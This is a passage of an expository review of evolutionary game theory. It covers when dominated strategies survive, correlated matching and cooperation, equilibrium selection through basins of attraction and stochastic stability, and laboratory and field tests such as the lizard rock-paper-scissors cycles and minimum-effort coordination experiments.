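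Twin can survive with more than a tiny handicap. In Hofbauer and Sandholm's calculations, it keeps returning to at least 10% of the population under the Smith dynamics when it earns up to 0.31 less than Scissors, and to at least 1% when it earns up to 0.66 less. Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, in which people compare a strategy with the population average, the corresponding limits are 0.14 and 0.22. Twin does better under the Smith dynamics because people with very low payoffs readily switch to any strategy that earns more.

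Their general theorem covers every process that meets four conditions: (1) small changes in payoffs or shares have only small effects on how the population moves; (2) growth rates and payoffs are positively correlated whenever the population is moving; (3) the population rests only at Nash equilibria; and (4) an unused strategy appears if it would be the best reply. For each such process, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points. Pure imitation doesn't meet the last two conditions, but a dominated strategy can survive under a small departure from it. In one example, Twin survives when people imitate nine tenths of the time and use the Smith rule otherwise.

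Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that people would avoid a strategy if they knew it was dominated. But they argue that in a large and complicated game, people may know what a strategy earns today without knowing that another one always earns more. This seems right, and it makes Akin's theorem weaker support for "as if" rationality than it first appears. An individual who always switched to the current best reply would never choose Twin, but doing that requires accurate knowledge of every payoff.

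Dominated strategies can also survive when players imitate one another. In *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) attribute their survival under innovative dynamics to the advantage these dynamics give rare strategies, and show that some reasonable ways of imitating also favour rare or common strategies. For example, suppose an imitator looks at three people, lists the different strategies they use and considers one from the list at random. If the population uses only two strategies, one with a 10% share is considered 13.6% of the time.

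### Threats that nobody tests

A strategy is weakly dominated if another never does worse and sometimes does better. Weibull shows that such a strategy can never be an ESS, but selection doesn't always remove it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two users of strategy B earn 100 each, two users of A earn 1 each, and when A meets B, A earns 100 and B earns 0. A weakly dominates B, since it does equally well against B and better against A. Under the replicator dynamics A does take over, but it takes about 100 units of time to grow from 1% to half the population, because it has an advantage only against other A-users. In other games, a weakly dominated strategy can survive if the opponents against which it does worse die out.

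This happens in the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson analysed a small version in *Learning to Be Imperfect* (1995). The sum is 4, and the proposer can offer an equal split, which the responder always accepts, or keep 3 and offer 1. Classical theory solves the game by backward induction, starting with the last decision and working back. A responder offered 1 does better to take it than to get nothing, so the proposer should offer 1.

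Now suppose that proposers and responders are two large populations evolving under the replicator dynamics. Responders who would accept a low offer do better than those who would refuse it, but only when some proposers make low offers. Those proposers do better than the rest only if more than two thirds of responders would accept. Below that level, low offers become rarer, and the advantage of accepting them shrinks.

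If half the proposers offer an equal split at first, the outcome depends on whether more than a third of responders would accept a low offer. If 30% would, their share rises to about 50% by the time low offers have disappeared. It then stops rising because everybody offers an equal split, though the other half of the responders would still refuse anything less. If 40% would accept at the start, their share passes two thirds while some proposers still make low offers, and low offers take over. If every starting mix is equally likely, the chance of ending with equal splits is exactly one third.

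In the ultimatum game, the equal split is a Nash equilibrium, but it relies on responders being prepared to reject low offers that a rational responder would accept. Selection doesn't remove this strategy because nobody makes the low offers that would trigger a rejection. Mailath therefore concludes that evolutionary game theory gives little support to backward induction.

How long such an equilibrium lasts depends on the share of responders who would accept a low offer. When no one makes low offers, selection doesn't affect this share, so it can drift. If it drifts above two thirds, low offers become profitable and spread. Occasional mistakes by proposers also raise the share, because responders who accept a low offer earn more than those who refuse it. Mistakes by responders counteract this if they are equally likely to bring in accepting and refusing types, because they then pull the share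 back towards a half.

When both kinds of mistake are rare, equal splits can last only if responders make mistakes at least 5.8 times as often as proposers. At ten times the proposers' rate, about 53% of responders would accept a low offer. If the two rates are equal, that share rises above two thirds and the population ends with low offers. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson gave a reason to expect more mistakes from responders. A wrong response to a rare offer barely lowers a responder's average payoff, so there is little pressure to learn the right one. This makes the result plausible, but the prediction then depends on error rates, which are hard to measure.

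*Strictly Dominated Strategies in the Replicator-Mutator Dynamics* studies populations in which strategies are copied with occasional errors. As these errors become very rare, the rest points approach Nash equilibria, which contain no strictly dominated strategies (those that always earn less than some alternative). But the errors can introduce a few users of such a strategy, and those few can affect which equilibrium the population approaches.

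### When like meets like

Akin's theorem assumes random matching. If individuals with the same strategy meet more often than they would by chance, selection can favour a strictly dominated strategy even under the replicator dynamics.

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma again, and suppose that each individual meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. If cooperators have a share x, the average payoffs are

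cooperator: 3r + 3(1 − r)x

defector: 1 + 4(1 − r)x

Cooperators therefore do better when 3r − 1 is greater than (1 − r)x. A few cooperators can invade a population of defectors if r is above a third. Cooperators take over completely only if r is at least a half, because defectors gain more from random encounters when cooperators are common. Between those values, the two types coexist.

| Chance of being matched with one's own type | Where the population ends up |
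|---|---|
| 0 | No cooperators |
| 25% | No cooperators |
| 40% | One third cooperators |
| 50% or more | All cooperators |

If helping has a fixed cost c to the helper and a fixed benefit b to the partner, there is a single threshold, and cooperation spreads when rb is greater than c. Here r is how much more likely a cooperator is than a defector to be matched with a cooperator. Hamilton derived this rule for helping relatives. Relatives are the obvious source of such matching, but it also occurs when offspring stay near their parents or when cooperators can recognise each other.

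Defecting still earns more against any given opponent. Cooperators do better on average because they get better opponents.

Brian Skyrms's "Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision" (1994) connects this question to a dispute about rational choice. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can't affect what the other player does, so this theory recommends defecting, even if the other player is very likely to make the same choice. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* evaluates an act by what one should expect, given that one performs it. Someone playing against a near-copy of themselves should expect cooperation if they cooperate and defection if they defect, so Jeffrey's original theory can recommend cooperating.

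The payoffs above have the same form as Jeffrey's because the chance of meeting a cooperator depends on the individual's own strategy, just as his probabilities depend on the act. Skyrms concluded that selection with correlated matching can violate causal decision theory and spread a strictly dominated strategy to the whole population.

The fact that selection favours cooperation here doesn't show that Jeffrey was right about what people should do. A cooperator that defected on a single occasion would gain 2 or 1, depending on its opponent, without changing what the opponent did. Selection favours cooperation because, over many encounters, individuals that inherit it meet cooperative partners more often than defectors do. A causal decision theorist can accept all of that and still recommend defecting to anyone who faces the choice once.

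### Putting a rational agent in selection's place

Biologists often predict which trait will evolve by asking what a rational individual would choose if it wanted to maximize its fitness. Elliott Sober called this the heuristic of personification, and argued in *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution* (1998) that it can mislead. In his first case, the one just described, a rational agent defects because defection dominates however the players are matched, while selection can favour cooperation if players are matched with their own kind often enough. Deliberation and selection agree when matching is random. Sober acknowledged that his argument assumes rational agents follow the dominance principle, which some decision theorists reject.

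One reply keeps the principle but denies that it applies to the original payoff table. What evolves is a strategy carried by many individuals, and the matching rule is part of what determines its success. With r at 60%, a rare defector among cooperators meets another defector 60% of the time and a cooperator 40% of the time, so it earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6. A rare cooperator among defectors earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. A table that takes account of the matching looks like this:

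| Payoff to the strategy on the left | In a population of cooperators | In a population of defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1.8 |
| Defect | 2.6 | 1 |

Cooperation now dominates defection, so an agent choosing a strategy for a whole line of descendants would cooperate, and a causal decision theorist would agree. If r is 40%, a defector's payoff against a cooperator rises from 2.6 to 3.4, and a cooperator's payoff against a defector falls from 1.8 to 1.2. The game then resembles Hawk-Dove, with the same mix of one third cooperators as before.

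The reply works, but it makes the heuristic less useful. The modeller has to work out who meets whom and include the result in the payoff table before the imagined agent can reach the right answer, and by then the modeller can predict what will evolve from the table alone.

Sober's second case is a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times. Rational players should defect in the last round, since there is no later round to affect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they should defect there too, and so on back to the first. But suppose a population contains only Tit for Tat and unconditional defectors, and each match lasts ten rounds. Two Tit for Tat players earn 30 each and two defectors 10 each. When the types meet, the defector earns 14 and Tit for Tat 9. Tit for Tat therefore spreads whenever its share is above about 6%, whether or not anybody knows when the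 match will end.

Part of the contrast arises because the list has only two strategies. A rational player limited to these two would also pick Tit for Tat if enough others did. With a longer list, a mutant that copies Tit for Tat but defects in the last round earns 32 against Tit for Tat and can invade. A mutant that defects in the last two rounds can then invade that population, and selection may repeat the backward induction one mutant at a time.

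Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied populations in which mutation keeps all the strategies present. If the list contains only players who cooperate conditionally up to some round and then defect, a population with rare enough mutation can settle close to defection from the first round. They then added players who cooperate in the first two rounds regardless of what the opponent does, and others who defect first but respond to that opening cooperation. Defection from the start is still the only Nash equilibrium outcome, but for some payoffs and match lengths the population cycles through different mixtures and cooperation keeps returning. So Sober's conclusion can hold even when the list includes the strategies needed for backward induction, though not for every such list.

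A review of the philosopher Samir Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists six areas he discusses in which adaptation and rationality diverge: cooperation, fairness, trust, intransitive preferences, risky choice and choices over time. Risk can make them diverge even when individuals don't interact. Suppose one behaviour triples the number of its carriers in a good year and cuts it to 30% in a bad one, while another multiplies it by 1.2 every year. If good and bad years are equally likely, the first has the higher expected growth, at 1.65. But after ten good years and ten bad ones, in any order, its carriers have fallen to about a third of their original number, while carriers of the safe behaviour have increased 38-fold. An agent who wanted the most expected offspring would choose the risky behaviour, while one who wanted the highest long-run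 growth rate would choose the safe one. A modeller has to work out how the two populations grow before knowing which goal to give the agent.

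## Can selection settle which equilibrium is played?

In the team-effort game with teams of two, each player gets 5 if both choose high effort. A player who chooses high effort alone gets 0, and a player who chooses low effort always gets 3. "Everyone high" and "everyone low" are therefore both strict equilibria. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story in which hunters catch a stag only if they all take part, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone.

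Reasoning alone doesn't tell a player which equilibrium to expect. The stricter definitions of equilibrium don't help either, because strict equilibria survive them.

An agreement to choose high effort may not help two partners coordinate, for a reason that Mailath credits to Robert Aumann. Suppose a player received 4 instead of 3 for low effort when the partner chose high. Each player would then want the other to choose high effort, whatever they themselves planned to do, so both would promise it. Neither could infer the other's plan from that promise. In other games the players prefer different equilibria, so they would have to bargain over which one to agree on.

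A population can end up at one equilibrium because of where it started, or because rare errors eventually push it there.

### Where the population starts

High effort has an invasion barrier of 40%. Under any process in which the more successful strategy spreads, a population therefore ends at high effort if more than 60% of it starts there, and at low effort if less than 60% does. The starting states that lead to an outcome are called its basin of attraction. If every starting share is equally likely, the population has a 40% chance of ending at high effort.

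The difference in basin size can be much larger. In another of Mailath's examples, two users of strategy H earn 100 each, two users of L earn 1 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. Both strategies are strict equilibria, but H spreads whenever its share is above 1%, so its basin is 100 times as large as L's.

In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), Brian Skyrms used basins of attraction to study fairness. In his model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, two people divide a cake of ten slices. Each demands from 0 to 10 slices. If the demands add up to ten or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly ten is an equilibrium, though most people would say that each should obviously ask for five. Asking what people would choose before they knew which side they would be on doesn't single out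 the equal split, because a 7–3 split also gives them 5 slices on average.

In a population where everyone demands 5 of the 10 slices, anyone who demands more gets nothing and anyone who demands less gets less, so fair division is stable. A population in which two thirds demand 4 and one third demand 6 is also stable. Those who demand 4 always get it, while those who demand 6 get 6 from them and nothing from one another, which also averages 4. A newcomer who demands 5 gets nothing from those who demand 6 and averages only 3.3. This population wastes a fifth of the cake on average, because two people who demand 6 both get nothing and two people who demand 4 leave two slices uneaten.

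Skyrms ran the replicator dynamics from many random starting mixes of the eleven demands, and about 62% of them led to fair division. This figure estimates the size of fair division's basin of attraction, which is the probability of fairness only if real populations start from random mixes.

The result is much stronger if people meet their own type more often than by chance. Greedy people then meet each other more often and get nothing, while fair people more often meet each other and get half each. If r is again the chance of being matched with one's own type, everyone in the mix of 4s and 6s still averages 4, but a newcomer who demands 5 now averages 3.3 + 5r, which is more than 4 once r passes about 13%. The encyclopedia's diagrams for a population with demands of 4, 5 and 6 show that fair division is almost certain at a correlation of 0.2. Correlation also makes fair division more likely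 with all eleven demands. Skyrms called this "perhaps, a beginning of an explanation" of the concept of justice, which seems about right. The model shows that a little correlation would be enough, but whether people had that much is a historical question.

A population can also leave a bad equilibrium if its members exchange signals before they play. Suppose everyone chooses low effort and nobody uses a certain gesture. A mutant makes the gesture, chooses high effort with anyone who makes it too, and chooses low effort with everyone else. It earns 3 against non-mutants, the same as they earn against each other, and 5 against other mutants, so it spreads. Mailath takes results like this as strong evidence that selection can destabilize inefficient outcomes, but the argument requires a signal that isn't already in general use.

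### Counting errors

The ESS test and the replicator dynamics both deal with the effects of a single disturbance. Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young pointed out in 1990 that real populations face small shocks all the time, and that an unlikely run of shocks can carry a population from one basin into another. They asked where the population would spend its time in the very long run. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, defines a state as stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there doesn't shrink to zero as the shocks become very rare.

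In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), Kandori, Mailath and Rob worked this out for games with two strategies. In a simple version of their model, 100 people play the team-effort game, and everyone meets everyone else equally often. Each period, everyone adopts the strategy that earned more in the previous period, except that each person has a 1% chance of choosing the other strategy instead.

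If everyone chooses low effort, a few errors make no difference, because the people who made them earn less than the others and switch back. High effort takes over only if about 60 people make an error in the same period. If everyone chooses high effort, about 40 errors are enough to make low effort the better choice. Forty simultaneous errors are about 10^40 times as likely as sixty. The population therefore spends almost all its time at low effort, where everyone earns 3 instead of 5.

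The starting point no longer matters, because errors can eventually take the population from any state to any other. Young published a similar model the same year. People in that model form their expectations more haphazardly, but it gives the same answer for games of this kind.

Low effort wins because it is risk dominant, meaning it is the better reply to someone who is equally likely to choose either strategy. Against such a partner, high effort averages 2.5 and low effort earns 3. In a two-strategy coordination game, the risk-dominant strategy always has the larger basin, and Kandori and his colleagues proved that a large population ends up playing it. If both strategies have the same worst payoff, as in the game with payoffs of 100 and 1, the equilibrium with the higher payoff is also the risk-dominant one.

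Mailath uses the model to explain why cooperation is harder in large groups. If mutual high effort paid 8, high effort would be risk dominant in teams of two, because it would be the better choice once 37.5% of the population chose it. In a team of three, both partners have to choose high effort, and the threshold rises to 61%. In a team of five it is 78%. Preferences are the same in each case, but having more partners makes it more likely that at least one chooses low effort.

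Selten's trembling-hand test also used small mistakes to choose among equilibria. Blume notes that those mistakes exist only in the players' minds, while the errors in these models are real events that move the population. This makes the evolutionary method more attractive, but the equilibrium it selects then depends on facts about errors.

### Which errors do people make?

James Bergin and Bart Lipman proved in 1996 that if the error rate can differ from state to state, a suitable choice of rates will select any strict equilibrium of any game. In the example with 100 people, if people at low effort still make errors 1% of the time but people at high effort make them less than about 0.1% of the time, sixty errors at low effort become more likely than forty at high effort, and the population spends most of its time at high effort. Such a difference is plausible, since people who earn 5 may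 have less reason to experiment than people who earn 3.

Lawrence Blume had already shown in 1994 that the risk-dominant equilibrium is still selected if error rates depend only on how much the two strategies' payoffs differ. An error lowers a player's payoff by 3 in the low-effort equilibrium and by 2 in the high-effort one. If people make errors less often when they lose more by them, errors are rarer in the low-effort equilibrium, which also takes more errors to upset. Mailath suggests that Bergin and Lipman's result needs something besides payoff differences, such as one strategy being harder to learn.

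The disagreement is partly empirical. In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) had groups of 20 people play a coordination game for 200 rounds. Everyone wanted to match the others, but two subgroups (11 and 9 people in the first version) preferred to match on different actions. More than 92% of choices were best replies to the population's choices in the previous round. Deviations became rarer over time, and their likelihood depended on the payoff from the best reply but not on the payoff from the deviation. The 1993 models assume instead that deviations are equally likely in all situations.

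This is awkward for Blume's defence of risk dominance, which requires people to respond to the difference between the two payoffs. In the team-effort game, the best reply pays 5 at high effort and 3 at low effort. If people make fewer errors when the best reply pays well, errors will be rarer at high effort, as Bergin and Lipman's argument requires. In the example, errors would have to be about ten times rarer at high effort than at low effort, and an experiment on a different game can't show whether they would be.

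Other experiments agree on some points but not others. Newton (2018) surveys several in *Evolutionary Game Theory: A Renaissance*. In one, by Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax, about 96% of choices were best replies. Errors were rarer when they reduced the player's payoff by more, and more common after the player's payoff had just fallen. Lim and Neary think their own data are better for detecting the effect of payoffs, because half of Mäs and Nax's treatments had a range of only six payoffs, compared with 80 in theirs. In both experiments, people deviated more often in the direction they preferred.

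Some of these choices may not be errors. In *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*, Tosun and Navarro-Martinez counted a choice as a mistake only if people would have changed it, and concluded that most departures from standard rationality reflect preferences. Their games were social dilemmas, so the result may not carry over to coordination games.

The type of error also matters in bargaining. Suppose employers and workers have to settle on one of several contracts and get nothing if they choose different ones. The contract that becomes the norm in the long run depends on how people deviate:

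| How likely errors are | Errors in any direction | Errors only towards contracts that favour one's own side |
|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | Nash bargaining solution |
| Costlier errors are rarer | Logit bargaining solution | Egalitarian solution |

The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got, and the egalitarian solution gives both the same gain. For example, if an employer's gain plus twice a worker's gain must add up to 12, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give the employer 6 and the worker 3, but the egalitarian solution gives each of them 4. In *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, Hwang, Lim and colleagues consider the egalitarian solution the most likely norm, because they found in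 experiments that people made errors less often when they stood to lose more by them, and tended to err in their own favour.

People's attitude to risk affects which equilibrium they reach, even if errors are completely random. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that in games like the stag hunt, populations whose appetite for risk is above a threshold end up at the equilibrium with the higher payoff, and the rest end up at the one with the better worst case. To reach the higher payoff in the team-effort game, people would have to prefer an even chance of 5 or nothing to a certain 3. Some might, but most would probably take the 3.

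### How long is the long run?

Even if errors occur as the 1993 models assume, the prediction may never come true. With 100 people and an error rate of 1%, forty simultaneous errors happen about once in 10^52 periods. If a period is a day, the universe is about 5 × 10^12 periods old. A population that starts at high effort would therefore stay there on any practical timescale, even though the theory selects low effort. In a group of ten, four errors are enough, and the average wait is about 500,000 periods, or nearly 1,400 years.

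Glenn Ellison answered in 1993 that people usually deal with a few neighbours, not the whole population. If the 100 people are arranged in a ring, each plays only with the person on either side. When one neighbour chooses low effort, high effort averages 2.5, so low effort is better. If two adjacent people switch to low effort by mistake, they will therefore stay there, and the people next to them will switch in the next period. Low effort spreads around the ring within 49 periods. Including the wait for the two errors, this takes fewer than 200 periods on average.

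High effort doesn't spread in the same way. A block of high-effort people surrounded by low-effort people shrinks from both ends, because the person at each end has one low-effort neighbour. Local interaction therefore makes the prediction relevant on a human timescale by making the better equilibrium fragile.

People can also change their behaviour together. Newton points out that even if joint decisions are uncommon, they may still be much more common than the errors that the standard models rely on. In a model he developed with colleagues, small groups within a team meet and agree what to do. Medium-sized teams end up at the higher-payoff equilibrium. In large teams the small groups have too little influence, so these teams end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. The behaviour of small teams depends on the teams around them.

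### Learners who muddle through

In the 1993 models, people always find the best reply and only then make an occasional error. In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson (1994) made the learning itself unreliable. Their companion paper with Richard Vaughan works out the mathematics. Now and then a person compares their recent payoff, which depends partly on luck, with a fixed target. If the payoff falls short, they give up their strategy and copy that of a random member of the population, very occasionally making a mistake in the copying.

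One copying error is enough to start a move away from an equilibrium. Unlucky payoffs can then take the population out of the basin one person at a time, which can happen much sooner than forty simultaneous errors.

Selection can also favor high effort. Suppose people always give up a strategy that earns 0 and give up one that earns 5 only 1% of the time, with the probability falling linearly in between, so that they give up a strategy that earns 3 about 41% of the time. A lone low-effort person in a high-effort population gives up low effort 41% of the time, while the others give up high effort 1% of the time. Low effort is then 41 times as likely to lose its only user as to gain another. A lone high-effort person in a low-effort population always gives up high effort, but the others give up low effort 41% of the time, so high effort is only about 2.5 times as likely to lose its only user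 as to gain another. Leaving low effort still takes more steps than leaving high effort, but the early steps are so much more likely that a large population ends up spending most of its time at high effort.

With other assumptions about luck and hopes, Binmore and Samuelson's model selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, as the earlier models do. They also asked which learning rules would survive if the rules themselves competed. The surviving rules select the risk-dominant equilibrium under some conditions but not others. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports a similar effect in a repeated stag hunt between two simulated agents that don't know the payoffs. The agents reach the better outcome when they learn slowly and are prone to mistakes.

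Binmore and Samuelson don't regard this sensitivity as a defect, because if the details of learning change the outcome in a model, the setting in which people learn a game probably matters in reality, and a theory that ignored it would be wrong. They also distinguish between the long run, in which a population reaches an equilibrium that depends on where it began, and the "ultralong run", in which shocks have moved it between equilibria so often that its history no longer matters. Basins of attraction can be used to predict which equilibrium is played in the long run, and stochastic stability to predict it in the ultralong run. Predicting what a particular firm will do next year usually requires the long-run analysis.

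### Choosing among the theories

Larry Samuelson hoped in 1997 that evolutionary game theory would help solve the equilibrium selection problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that this hasn't happened. Definitions of evolutionary stability have multiplied, just as refinements of Nash equilibrium did. Theorists now have ESSs, evolutionarily stable sets, a further refinement of those sets, and several kinds of dynamic stability, which are all plausible but sometimes conflict. Mailath had warned in 1998 that the field could end up like the refinements literature, with many variations on its models and no persuasive general theory.

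The comparison is fair for definitions of stability, which theorists mostly judge by whether they give sensible answers in examples, but less fair for the models of learning and error. Newton argues that searching for a rule that leads to Nash equilibrium, and then to one particular equilibrium, begs the question. Different situations may call for different rules, and researchers can find out which ones people use without first deciding what outcome those rules should lead to.

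Experiments can measure how often people choose the best reply and what their deviations depend on, but as Lim and Neary acknowledge, nobody can run an experiment for an infinite time. Researchers still need a model to get from the measured errors to the equilibrium where a population would spend most of its time, and small differences in the errors can change which equilibrium the model selects.

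## Do real animals and people behave as the models predict?

A population model predicts where a population will settle and how it will change before then. One prediction can hold while the other fails, so a test that supports one may not support the other.

### Lizards with three strategies

Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different mating strategy. Orange males are aggressive, dominate blue males and hold large territories with many females. Blue males guard their mates, which keeps yellow males away. Yellow males have no territory of their own and sneak onto other males', which works well on the large territories of orange males. Orange therefore beats blue, blue beats yellow, and yellow beats orange.

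In *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, Sinervo and Lively (1996) put estimates from field data into an ESS model of this contest. Lively told The New York Times (2026) that Sinervo thought of the game in a coffee shop while they were puzzling over their data. Since the data had suggested the model, the fit between them was a weak test. Later work gave more support. According to Genome Biology's *Rock, paper, scissors, lizard* (2000), Zamudio and Sinervo found that each type is strong against one rival and weak against the other. The shares of the three colours also rise and fall in turn, over about five years.

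The model assumed, as biologists long had, that three variants of a single gene produced the three colours, but this turned out to be wrong. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) compared the DNA of 44 orange, 45 blue and 20 yellow males and found only two variants. Every orange male had two copies of the orange variant. Nearly all the blue males had at least one copy of the blue variant, but so did 16 of the 20 yellow males. A male with the blue variant probably turns yellow if he can't get a territory. Some yellow males do turn blue late in the breeding season, usually when a territory becomes vacant.

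Field records from 14 years fit this explanation. Blue and yellow males became common or rare together, and orange males did the opposite. With three variants, a good year for one colour should have been a slightly bad year for each of the others.

Yellow is therefore a conditional strategy, since sneaking is better than not mating. This makes the system more stable. In simulated populations of 100 lizards, Corl and colleagues found that a gene variant disappeared within 1,000 generations in 91% of runs of the old model, but in only 3% of runs of the new model when 40% of the lizards with the blue variant became yellow.

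The old model also took 44 generations to complete a cycle, while one version of the new model took six, close to the five years seen in nature. Other versions don't cycle at all, and climate or selection on females may contribute to the cycles in nature. So the evidence that the payoffs are circular is stronger than the evidence that they alone drive the cycles.

### One population or two

A single Hawk-Dove population should settle at a mix of the two strategies, while if two populations meet only each other, one should become all Hawks and the other all Doves. A classical theorist can't tell from the payoff table alone which outcome to expect.

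In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (2011), Oprea, Henwood and Friedman tested the Hawk-Dove prediction on eight groups of students, seven of 12 and one of 10. When two Hawks met, each earned 0, and when two Doves met, each earned 9. When a Hawk met a Dove, the Hawk earned 15 and the Dove 3. With these payoffs, a single population should settle at two thirds Hawks.

Each group played for twenty periods of two minutes. The computer gave everyone a random strategy at the start of a period, and players could then switch as often as they liked while their earnings accumulated. In ten of the periods everyone played against everyone else, and in the other ten each half of the group played only against the other half. The students knew about both arrangements but did not know which one was in force, and nothing on their screens made it obvious.

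| | One population, predicted | One population, observed | Two populations, predicted | Two populations, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Hawks overall | 67% | About 67% | 50% | About halfway from 67% to 50% |
| Gap between the more and less hawkish halves | 21 points, by chance | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |

The single population matched the equilibrium closely, even though everyone would have earned more in a population of Doves. With two populations, the same students moved towards the predicted split but hadn't reached it after two minutes. The share of Hawks rose at first, perhaps because the two sides were feuding, and then began to fall. Time to adjust seems to matter, since in an earlier experiment by Friedman with only 10 to 16 rounds, two populations came close to the predicted split in just 14%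 of cases.

The random starting strategies also gave some evidence about the dynamics. Under the replicator dynamics, whichever half starts with more Hawks should end up playing Hawk. The weaker assumption that better-paid strategies gain on worse-paid ones implies this only when one half starts above two thirds Hawks and the other below. In the experiment, starting with more Hawks had a clear effect only when the two halves started on opposite sides of that threshold. This supports the broad family of payoff-following dynamics more than the replicator dynamics specifically, but it rests on only 58 periods.

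### Going round in circles

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (2013), Cason, Friedman and Hopkins had groups of eight play several versions of Rock-Paper-Scissors. In every version, the equilibrium was 25% each for two of the moves and 50% for the third. The models predict that cycles persist in the "unstable" versions, where losing subtracted more from a player's payoff than winning added, and die away in the "stable" version, where winning added more.

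When players could adjust continuously, the groups cycled in the predicted direction, and they reversed direction when the experimenters reversed which moves beat which. As predicted, the cycles were also larger in the unstable games. But they didn't die away in the stable game, where each move's share kept swinging by several percentage points.

The size of the cycles helps distinguish imitation from best reply. In the unstable games, cycles should widen under the replicator dynamics until nearly everyone is using the same move at once. If people instead move towards the current best reply, the cycles should settle at a fixed, smaller size. The observed cycles were smaller still, which is consistent with people aiming for the best reply but often missing it. However, players could see a coloured map of what every possible choice was earning at that moment, so nobody needed to copy anyone.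 People with less information might well behave more like imitators.

Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles in the stable game when everyone chose at the same time in separate rounds. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) argued that their counting method contained two mathematical mistakes and had missed significant cycles.

A larger experiment also found cycles when people played in separate rounds. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, divided 360 students into 60 groups of six, who played 300 rounds in random pairs. A tie paid 1, a loss paid 0, and a win paid between 1.1 and 100, depending on the group. After each round, players learned only their own result and their opponent's move. Apart from one group whose members rarely changed moves, the students played Rock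 36% of the time, Paper 33% and Scissors 32%, very close to equilibrium. Yet 48 of the other 59 groups cycled in the predicted direction, from slightly too much Rock to slightly too much Paper and then Scissors.

Wang and colleagues then measured how often players repeated or changed their move after wins, ties and losses. Winners tended to repeat their move. When a win paid at least 2, losers tended to switch to the move that would have beaten their opponent's last one, so someone whose Rock had lost to Paper often played Scissors next. The table compares the observed cycles with those predicted from the measured switching rates. The predictions in the last column are based on the assumption that a player's next move depends only on their own last move, whatever the result.

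| Payoff for a win | Observed cycles per 300 rounds | Predicted from reactions to wins, ties and losses | Predicted from own last move only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.3 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 7.8 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 9.0 | −0.7 |
| 9 | 6.6 | 5.4 | −2.3 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 5.1 | −2.4 |

The match is impressive, but the switching rates come from the same groups whose cycles they are used to explain. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019) also cautions that the rule only describes behaviour and that nobody has explained how people learn these rates.

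Average play in these experiments roughly matches the equilibrium, and the cycles support the dynamic approach. Neither experiment gives much support to the replicator dynamics in particular. Cycles persist even in stable games, but this is less of a problem for the models than it seems, because chance keeps disturbing the balance in small groups.

### Settling for less

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports a laboratory experiment that closely resembles the team-effort game. In groups of 14 to 16, each person chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. Someone who chose 7 when another member chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

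Each of the seven effort levels is a strict Nash equilibrium if everybody chooses it. First choices varied widely, but by the tenth round 72% of people were choosing the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, and 96% chose the highest level by the fifth round. When effort became costly again, 84% dropped to the lowest level within five rounds.

Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, pointed out that evolutionary stability predicts this collapse. Suppose everyone chooses 7 and one person drops to 1. That person's earnings fall from $1.30 to 70 cents, but everyone else's fall to 10 cents. Selection favours whoever earns more than the others, so low effort spreads. (A strict equilibrium is always an ESS when individuals from a large population meet in pairs, but here one person affects the whole group at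 once.)

The prediction is right, but the mechanism is probably wrong, because people had no reason to give up 60 cents just to get ahead of the others. Crawford concluded that the explanation "cannot be literally evolutionary" and gave a central role to uncertainty about what others would do. In a group of 15, if each of the other 14 has a 5% chance of choosing low effort, the chance that at least one does is 51%.

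Results for pairs fit this explanation. When people changed partners every round, effort drifted without a clear trend. When they kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds, possibly because they could influence what their partner did next. Population models usually leave out that kind of influence.

In another version, players in groups of nine earned more when the group's median effort was higher and less when their own choice was far from the median. With three minor exceptions, every group converged within ten rounds on the equilibrium determined by its initial median, which is good evidence for basins of attraction.

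### What is the fitness of a custom?

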